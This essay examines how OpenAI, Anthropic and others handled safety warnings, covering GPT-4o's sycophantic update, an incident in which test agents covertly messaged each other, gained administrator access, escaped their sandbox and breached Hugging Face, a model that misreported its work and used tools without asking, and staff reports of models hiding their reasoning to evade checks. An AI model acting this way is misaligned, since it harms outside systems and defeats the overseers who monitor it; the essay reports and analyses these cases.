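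The documents are also incomplete. Sutskever had written a similar memo criticising Brockman, and at the end of the deposition the lawyers were still arguing about whether he had to hand it over. Lawyers also ask questions that help their clients. Molo drew out the accusations, and OpenAI's lawyer drew out how little Sutskever had checked. Neither had a duty to find out what Kwon had actually advised. Even careful reporters introduce errors. Bloomberg wrote that Murati had recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, while Khaleej Times reported that she was describing Altman.

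### A verdict about a deadline

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, so it did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, Michigan Public reported in *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

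Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust (the duty to use donated money for its promised purpose) and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in 2024. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. The jury found that any harm to Musk came before those dates. Altman's dismissal came later, so it was not the harm Musk was suing over. His lawyers used it mainly as evidence that Altman and Brockman were dishonest and no longer served the charity.

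The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a duty to its donors or whether its leaders had enriched themselves improperly. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued. Nobody asked the jurors to rule on whether Altman had lied to his board.

Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

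The trial was also a poor source of evidence on whether OpenAI's models were safe, because Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety or arguing about it at length. She did not let the lawyers respond when jurors asked about it. She said a court might one day hear a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". Musk said he would appeal. To succeed, he would first have to show that the court was wrong about the deadline, and doing so would not establish what Altman told Murati about the safety review.

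## What AI companies report about their own decisions

When a company publishes an account of its own mistake, nobody cross-examines the company, but the account can include facts that lawyers never asked about at the Musk trial, such as what testers thought of a model just before its release. OpenAI has described in detail both a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic have also explained several decisions to wait.

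### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest explanation, reports that as well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

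OpenAI made several changes for this update, including letting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affect the score that the model's answers earned in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour looked good. A small group of ordinary users tried the model, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as flattery, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

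The company had to decide whether a few experts' vague doubt was reason enough to hold back an update that users liked. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI treated trial users' approval of the model as a reason to discount the testers' unease, when that approval may have been weak evidence that the testers were right. People tend to like being flattered, so the good results should not have reassured anyone about sycophancy. Suppose the testers' unease implied a 30 per cent chance that the model was too sycophantic, and that a sycophantic model has a 90 per cent chance of doing well with trial users, compared with 60 per cent for an honest one. A successful trial would then raise the chance that the model is sycophantic to about 39 per cent.

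Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its testers. OpenAI says it heard and weighed the testers' doubts, so it overruled them rather than suppressed them. The testers' position was harder to defend at the time than it looks now. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, noted that odd models are common during development and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is either good or bad. OpenAI also had something like a hundred or more other signals to weigh against the testers' doubts.

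OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. This is a fair example of iterative deployment working, because real users exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed and OpenAI could undo the release. But five days is long enough to do harm when a product has 500 million weekly users. If the update had pushed one in 100,000 of them into a rash decision, that would have been 5,000 people.

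Afterwards OpenAI changed its release rules. It promised to treat deception, unreliability, hallucination (stating invented facts) and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. Someone still has to decide how strong a vague doubt must be to stop a launch. If testers feel uneasy about half of all new models, blocking all of those models would be impractical. A less drastic response is to delay the launch for a few days and ask the testers for examples of what bothers them. In this case, testers who had said the model felt "slightly off" might then have reported that "it agrees with everything I say".

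### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 26 August 2026 it published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a longer document, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They give an unusually precise record of what OpenAI's staff noticed and did.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. During earlier training runs, however, agents had begun using a shared internal service as a message board.

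| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a crash of the shared service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI shut down the service, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
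| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Stopping the test on 27 June might only have postponed the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about all the flaws the agents later used. But a halt would have given staff time to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages.

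OpenAI has not explained the on-call advice. The responders may have mistaken the suspicious activity for a normal part of the test, since agents taking ExploitGym are supposed to attack software. OpenAI was also used to models cheating, which it calls a long-standing problem common to all current frontier models. That familiarity may have led to a normalisation of deviance like the one at NASA.

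A team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and responders had described the board on 27 June. But the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about it or understand why the agents' messages mattered, according to OpenAI. They therefore treated the crash as a security fault to repair, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests. Within a day or so, the agents had found another way to reach the internet and built a new message board.

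OpenAI's account also differs from California's claim that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff followed up an internal alert, found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face, which supplied details that linked the two investigations. Either way, Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI realised that its agents might be responsible.

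### Suppressed, or misjudged and not passed on?

OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone asked to stop the test and was refused. On 27 June the advice was to continue, so leaders had no cautious advice to overrule. The alert failed because the people who assessed it underestimated how serious it was, and because what they had learned did not reach the leaders who needed it on 5 July. These failures came at the third and fourth of the five steps a warning must pass.

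The late-May observation is harder to classify because OpenAI doesn't say whether the team reported what it saw, to whom, or what answer it got. The team may have thought the behaviour harmless and told nobody. It may have filed a report that nobody read, or a manager may have told it to drop the matter, which would be suppression. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it passed on early warning signs, which fits any of these. Misjudgement and poor communication best explain the published record, but OpenAI wrote that record while facing lawsuits.

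The on-call staff may deserve less blame than they seem to in hindsight. A company that runs millions of automated tasks must receive many alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many others its staff investigated that month without finding anything serious. But the responders had already investigated the 27 June alert and found that agents were using a shared service in a way that nobody had authorised.

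The way OpenAI set up the test had also made it more dangerous. It ran ExploitGym without the safeguards in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, did not cover the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, giving a model the software and instructions used in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it requires a stronger sandbox and closer supervision.

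### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

After the attack, OpenAI adopted its rule on pausing runs, and staff now have 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

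The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was dangerous to stop it. The rule reverses this burden of proof, so staff must show that an alarm is false before they can continue a run. If the rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. However, the strictest version covers only the most severe alarms, and OpenAI was still defining severity in August. An official who regarded the message board as a curiosity might have put it in a lower category.

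How much the rule slows a run depends on how often staff can't dismiss an alarm in time. If that happened twice a week and each pause lasted four hours, a run would lose about 5 per cent of its time. That loss is small compared with the harm from another attack, but a research head with a deadline would notice it. Responders might also start dismissing alarms too readily, so it would help to check later whether the dismissed alarms were false.

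OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but hard to verify, because the company already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors it used to review past runs. The next dangerous behaviour may look different. Fortune also noted research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was aware of this and trained its models in ways meant to keep them from learning to hide their intentions.

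The new rule covers automated alarms. OpenAI also plans a procedure for employee reports, with clearer rules about which behaviour employees must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. That procedure would have mattered more than the new rule in late May, when people noticed the problem.

### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled launch

OpenAI's two-week pause in August was a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The company wanted time to strengthen the systems in which it trains and tests models. Besides the training it had halted, it held back a significant amount of research involving Astra or computer security until the work met a tougher standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

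eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the pause covered only one stage of training for models intended for release, and that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests. The company said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its largest planned run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI has not said whether any employee recommended the pause before the attack made it hard to avoid.

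In September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The company stopped that run, then halted training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. OpenAI reacted much faster than it had to forbidden internet access in May, probably because it had since been through the Hugging Face attack. No public account attributes the faster reaction to a warning from staff.

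Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents. A company that decides case by case when to slow down can end a slowdown at its own discretion.

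OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra planned for October 2026, is the best evidence that caution can prevail inside the company. The new model was better at complex work and less likely to leave a task unfinished. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. It was less likely to stay within users' limits and to describe accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that it sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when that could be unsafe.

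*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Users want a model that keeps working when a task gets difficult, but such a model may also ignore a limit that prevents it from finishing. A trial that counted only finished tasks would probably have favoured the new version, much as user ratings had favoured the flattering GPT-4o. This time OpenAI gave more weight to the evidence against release. Its 2025 rules had named deception as a reason to block a launch, but the company has not said that those rules determined this decision.

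OpenAI gave up a major launch shortly before its annual developer conference. It hopes to build later models from the same base, which would preserve some of the investment.

Staff probably influenced this decision more than they influenced the pauses, but it isn't clear how. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that OpenAI's own researchers found the problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* went further and attributed the decision to "safety concerns voiced by its researchers". Most of the coverage relies on one Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, so these articles don't independently confirm each other. The researchers may have urged the leaders to cancel the launch, or they may only have reported bad scores that left little to argue about.

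### Anthropic's voluntary delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, WPXI reported.

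Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work on safety, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This means giving up the work they would otherwise have done. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to launching models inside and outside the company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also gave up some of Anthropic's narrow lead.

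Investors did not seem to object to the delay. Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and one day of trading doesn't measure how much the delay will cost in lost sales. Still, the rise is a small piece of evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always punish a company for waiting.

Anthropic also announced a trial rule for models that advance the frontier. After training such a model, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A new model with hidden faults could pass them on to its successor or help build that successor faster than staff could test it. The wait gives people some time to examine the model first.

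Anthropic's two-week trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. Diario TI also reported that he presented the company's measures as experiments and not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

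Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether staff advice led to these decisions. Amodei has explained them mainly by saying that he changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the preceding months that safety work needed time to catch up, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. His staff may have persuaded him, or he may have reached that view before most of them.

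In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. It added that in other cases circumstances had compelled the company to act as it did, in ways outsiders could not easily see. An announced delay is easier to believe than a general claim of sacrifice, because outsiders can at least check whether a new model appears sooner than promised.

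### GPT-2 and the price of a false alarm

Some warnings may exaggerate the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of writing for several paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

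Many researchers thought the fear was exaggerated and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay also kept outside scientists from studying the full GPT-2 model for nine months. It was easy to get around, since two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model in August. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's caution may have been right even though no misuse was visible. Suppose the full model had a 2 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a delay caused one unit. The expected harm from release would be two units, so waiting would make sense even though 98 of 100 such delays would later look unnecessary. OpenAI could also release the model later, but it could not recall the model once thousands of people had downloaded it. In the meantime, it worked with outside researchers who studied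 whether people found the model's text convincing and whether software could detect it.

Anyone can use this reasoning to justify any delay by imagining a large enough harm. OpenAI had no reliable estimate of the risk, and admitted at the time that it was not sure its decision was right. The calculation also leaves out how a false alarm makes later warnings easier to dismiss. For years afterwards, sceptics could cite GPT-2 as a reason to ignore a new warning from an AI company, even one with better evidence.

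The warning about GPT-2 was also unusual because it came from the people in charge, so the public heard about it even though no serious misuse followed. Anthropic's delay may turn out like GPT-2's. If its next model causes no trouble, critics could say the extra weeks were wasted, while Anthropic could say they worked.

### What the companies leave out

OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update described a training mistake and listed some remedies. Its readers would have thought that better technology could solve the whole problem. Only a longer account three days later disclosed that expert testers had expressed doubts and that OpenAI had launched the update anyway. That account refers to the decision-makers only as "we", so readers can't tell whether the chief executive heard the testers' doubts or a product manager made the decision.

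OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face attack contain similar gaps. The company mentioned the alert of 27 June in one paragraph of its technical report, but left it out of the list of key events at the end of that report and out of the blog post, which most readers would see. OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". The weaker wording may reflect legal caution, since "should" comes closer to admitting fault.

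Outside experts checked only part of OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how the models had behaved. By OpenAI's description, neither assignment covered why its staff had let the test continue.

Companies may also disclose an incident only when someone else is about to. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU. Anthropic is a more reassuring example. It searched 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that Claude had broken into three organisations, although it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

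Public pressure can also affect how much a company explains. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it about a month later. The wait probably made the report more accurate, but for five weeks almost everything the public knew about OpenAI's decisions came from the company's brief statements.

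These reports are still useful, especially where they embarrass the company that wrote them. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that its testers were uneasy about GPT-4o and its on-call staff had advised against stopping the test. There is more reason to be careful with claims that flatter the company, such as how expensive a pause was or how well a new monitor would have worked.

The largest gap in these accounts is the decisions that nobody had a reason to write about. By the time of the flattery episode, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it did not say whether testers had felt uneasy about all five or only the last. Ignoring them was a serious mistake if only the last update had worried them, but the decision to launch is easier to defend if they had felt the same about the first four and those had caused no trouble.

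## What employees and advisers say

Employees can describe decisions that their companies had no reason to publish. An account's value depends largely on what its author saw directly, and outsiders can check more of it if the author gives their name.

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As joint head of the Superalignment team, he knew first-hand how much computing power it received. Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do.

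In July, TechYes' *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, a copy of an article in The Verge, relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. Both accounts could be true, because a team working late can finish every required test in a week and still have no time to look into an odd result.

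### Security warnings at OpenAI

In *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters article published by NDTV in November 2026, five unnamed people said that employees had been taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, similarly wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

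Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical safety projects at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. A hacker had broken into its internal messaging system in early 2023, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times article. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and that the real motive was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure, and said it had dealt with the breach before he joined. He therefore had no direct knowledge of its response to the breach, though he could judge the security he worked under.

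The most serious account comes from *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, another New York Times article, carried by DT Next. In the months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they worried the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees remained anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages, which are better evidence than memories. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it acknowledged in the article. OpenAI said it takes all such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

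The Times wrote that OpenAI ignored the two employees, but the executives replied to them. If the executives considered the danger and accepted it, they overruled the advice. Their answer about the release date suggests that they gave the danger little weight, in which case the warning failed at the fourth step. The emails also show that employees asked for more caution before the attack, which OpenAI's own reports don't mention. It isn't clear whether the two employees had in mind the test the agents escaped from, which OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover.

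Outsiders who reported security flaws described a similar reception. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, said his team's report on a different flaw stalled in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Both groups gain from publicity about their discoveries, but they don't depend on OpenAI for their salaries, and they describe the same slow response as its staff do. Wardle's experience also suggests that a warning could get through faster through friends at the company, whom a new employee may lack, than through the official channel.

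### The adult-content dispute

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer an "adult mode" for mature conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, spoke out against it inside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that she doubted OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers, and that the company's outside advisers on well-being had also warned against the feature.

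OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026 and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot reported that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Outsiders can't tell whether her dismissal was fair. The accusation might be true and the dismissal justified, the company might have punished her for objecting, or her managers might have taken a real complaint more seriously than usual because she had annoyed them. To find out, an investigator would need to see the complaint, learn when the company received it, and compare how the company treated other people facing similar accusations. OpenAI can't publish most of that without exposing the colleague who complained.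 Her former colleagues know only that a prominent critic of the feature is gone, so even a fair dismissal could discourage them from objecting.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved adult mode, which she had opposed. OpenAI was dropping other products at the time to concentrate on its main business, and that may have mattered more than the objections.

### Departures from Anthropic

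Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, and for the organisation, to let their values govern what they did. He named no particular decision, so the letter is better evidence of his unease than of what Anthropic had done.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September had a much larger effect. Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He told the New York Times that his worry had grown gradually, partly because of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and that "eventually it kind of snapped". His central claim was that the models were improving faster than anyone could learn to control them. Inside knowledge helps in judging whether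 that is true, but equally well-informed colleagues can disagree with him.

Several of his colleagues agreed. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to others, The Irish Times reported. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, according to *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Both used their own names and kept their jobs at the time, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates public criticism. Writing about giving up shares is a smaller sacrifice than doing it, though it could still damage a career at a company less tolerant of criticism.

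Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described a change of mind that had taken months, and he may have been writing the 3,800-word essay before the resignation. The uproar could have affected the essay's timing more than its content.

There is less public evidence from other companies. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". In these statements, neither accused an employer of rejecting a particular warning. Staff at Meta discussed Coxon's posts and how to organise, but the reporters named none of them. Former employees of xAI told The Verge in February 2026 that little remained of the company's safety team. Staff at these companies may say less publicly because their warnings are treated better,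 or because they are less confident that they can speak safely.

### Learning from failures or preventing them

David Robinson criticized OpenAI's methods. In October 2026, he resigned after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

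A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had made aircraft fly safely or kept a reactor from melting down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

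OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on its belief that AI will progress gradually. In a 2025 post on its approach to safety, the company wrote that it now expected a series of increasingly useful systems rather than one sudden leap to AGI, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. If that is right, a company that keeps its systems in the laboratory until it thinks they are perfect will discover the real problems later and all at once.

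The same post attributed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to the company's earlier belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had worked on that release and accused the company of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the cautious release was itself iterative deployment. He feared that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to wait would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Thiokol's engineers faced the same demand the night before the Challenger launch.

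Much of the disagreement is about whether a company can learn to prevent failures faster than the potential harm from them grows. Suppose the harm from a failure grows tenfold with each generation of models, and what the company learns halves the chance of failure each time. The expected harm still grows fivefold per generation, and keeping it constant would require cutting the chance of failure by nine-tenths each time. If the harm doubles each time, halving the chance is enough. Robinson believes the potential harm is now growing quickly, while OpenAI's case depends on it growing slowly enough for the company's learning to keep pace.

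Robinson's comparison with older industries is imperfect, because aviation became safe largely by investigating crashes, and careful certification didn't prevent the 737 MAX disasters. He also sets no date for the new science he calls for, so a company that followed his advice might have to stop for years. But airlines' trial and error involved one aircraft at a time, and regulators could ground a whole fleet afterwards. A company may not be able to recall an AI system that has copied itself elsewhere, or undo the harm from one that has helped someone release a pathogen.

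OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening the security of its research and testing. The pauses and the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra support the first claim, but they don't refute Robinson's objection that the company mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

Robinson's best first-hand evidence is about lack of time. He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to discuss big changes. A team that goes from one launch to the next may stay silent about its largest worries even if nobody fears speaking up or thinks it useless. Robinson also admitted to hiring a public relations firm, but said that the decision to speak was his alone.

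### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published an account based on information from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah reported that many employees doubted the companies could safely release their newest models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

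They worried that a more capable model may find ways to earn its rewards in reinforcement learning while evading the restrictions. They were also concerned that the most advanced internal models seemed to hide their reasoning or produce explanations that satisfied the people checking them. Each problem makes the other worse, because staff often rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it cheated.

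An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping the models inside the companies would not remove the danger, and that the company might hold back releases even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

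Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that Axios had not named these employees or printed any executive's answer to that charge. The accounts of deceptive models deserve more weight from outsiders, because they describe something employees could have seen in their own work, whereas the fear about profit is a prediction about what leaders will do.

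Two dozen sources are a lot for one news story but a tiny share of the workforce, since OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025. Many outlets repeated the story within a day, but they all relied on Axios's reporting.

### When companies listen

Some employees change what their companies do. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence at OpenAI and its rivals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. OpenAI replied that it welcomes internal debate but ultimately bases its policy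 on what it sees in its own technology.

These researchers are powerful because they are hard to replace. In 2025, competition for talent raised pay packages for the most sought-after to hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company $100 million, and losing one such researcher would cost it $50 million. If rejecting her advice makes her 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected cost of rejecting it is $5 million, far less than the cost of the delay. If 20 such researchers object, the expected cost of rejecting their advice equals the cost of the delay. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives now have to prioritise safety to keep their best researchers.

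The people with the best evidence don't necessarily have this kind of power. Hanna, the tester who reads the logs, is probably easier to replace than the inventor of a new training method, who may never open them. Her warning is more likely to be acted on if she can persuade him. A company that listens only to the staff who are hardest to replace will hear about the dangers that interest them and may miss others.

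Having many signatories helped most when the request was easy to grant. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Amodei's name appeared only after publication, perhaps because he didn't want his employees to feel pressured to sign.

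Given who signed it, the letter was hardly a rebellion. It was easy for executives to support because it asked a government to develop the means to slow down, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Employees can still use it later, because a leader who has signed it will find it awkward to oppose the tools it asks for.

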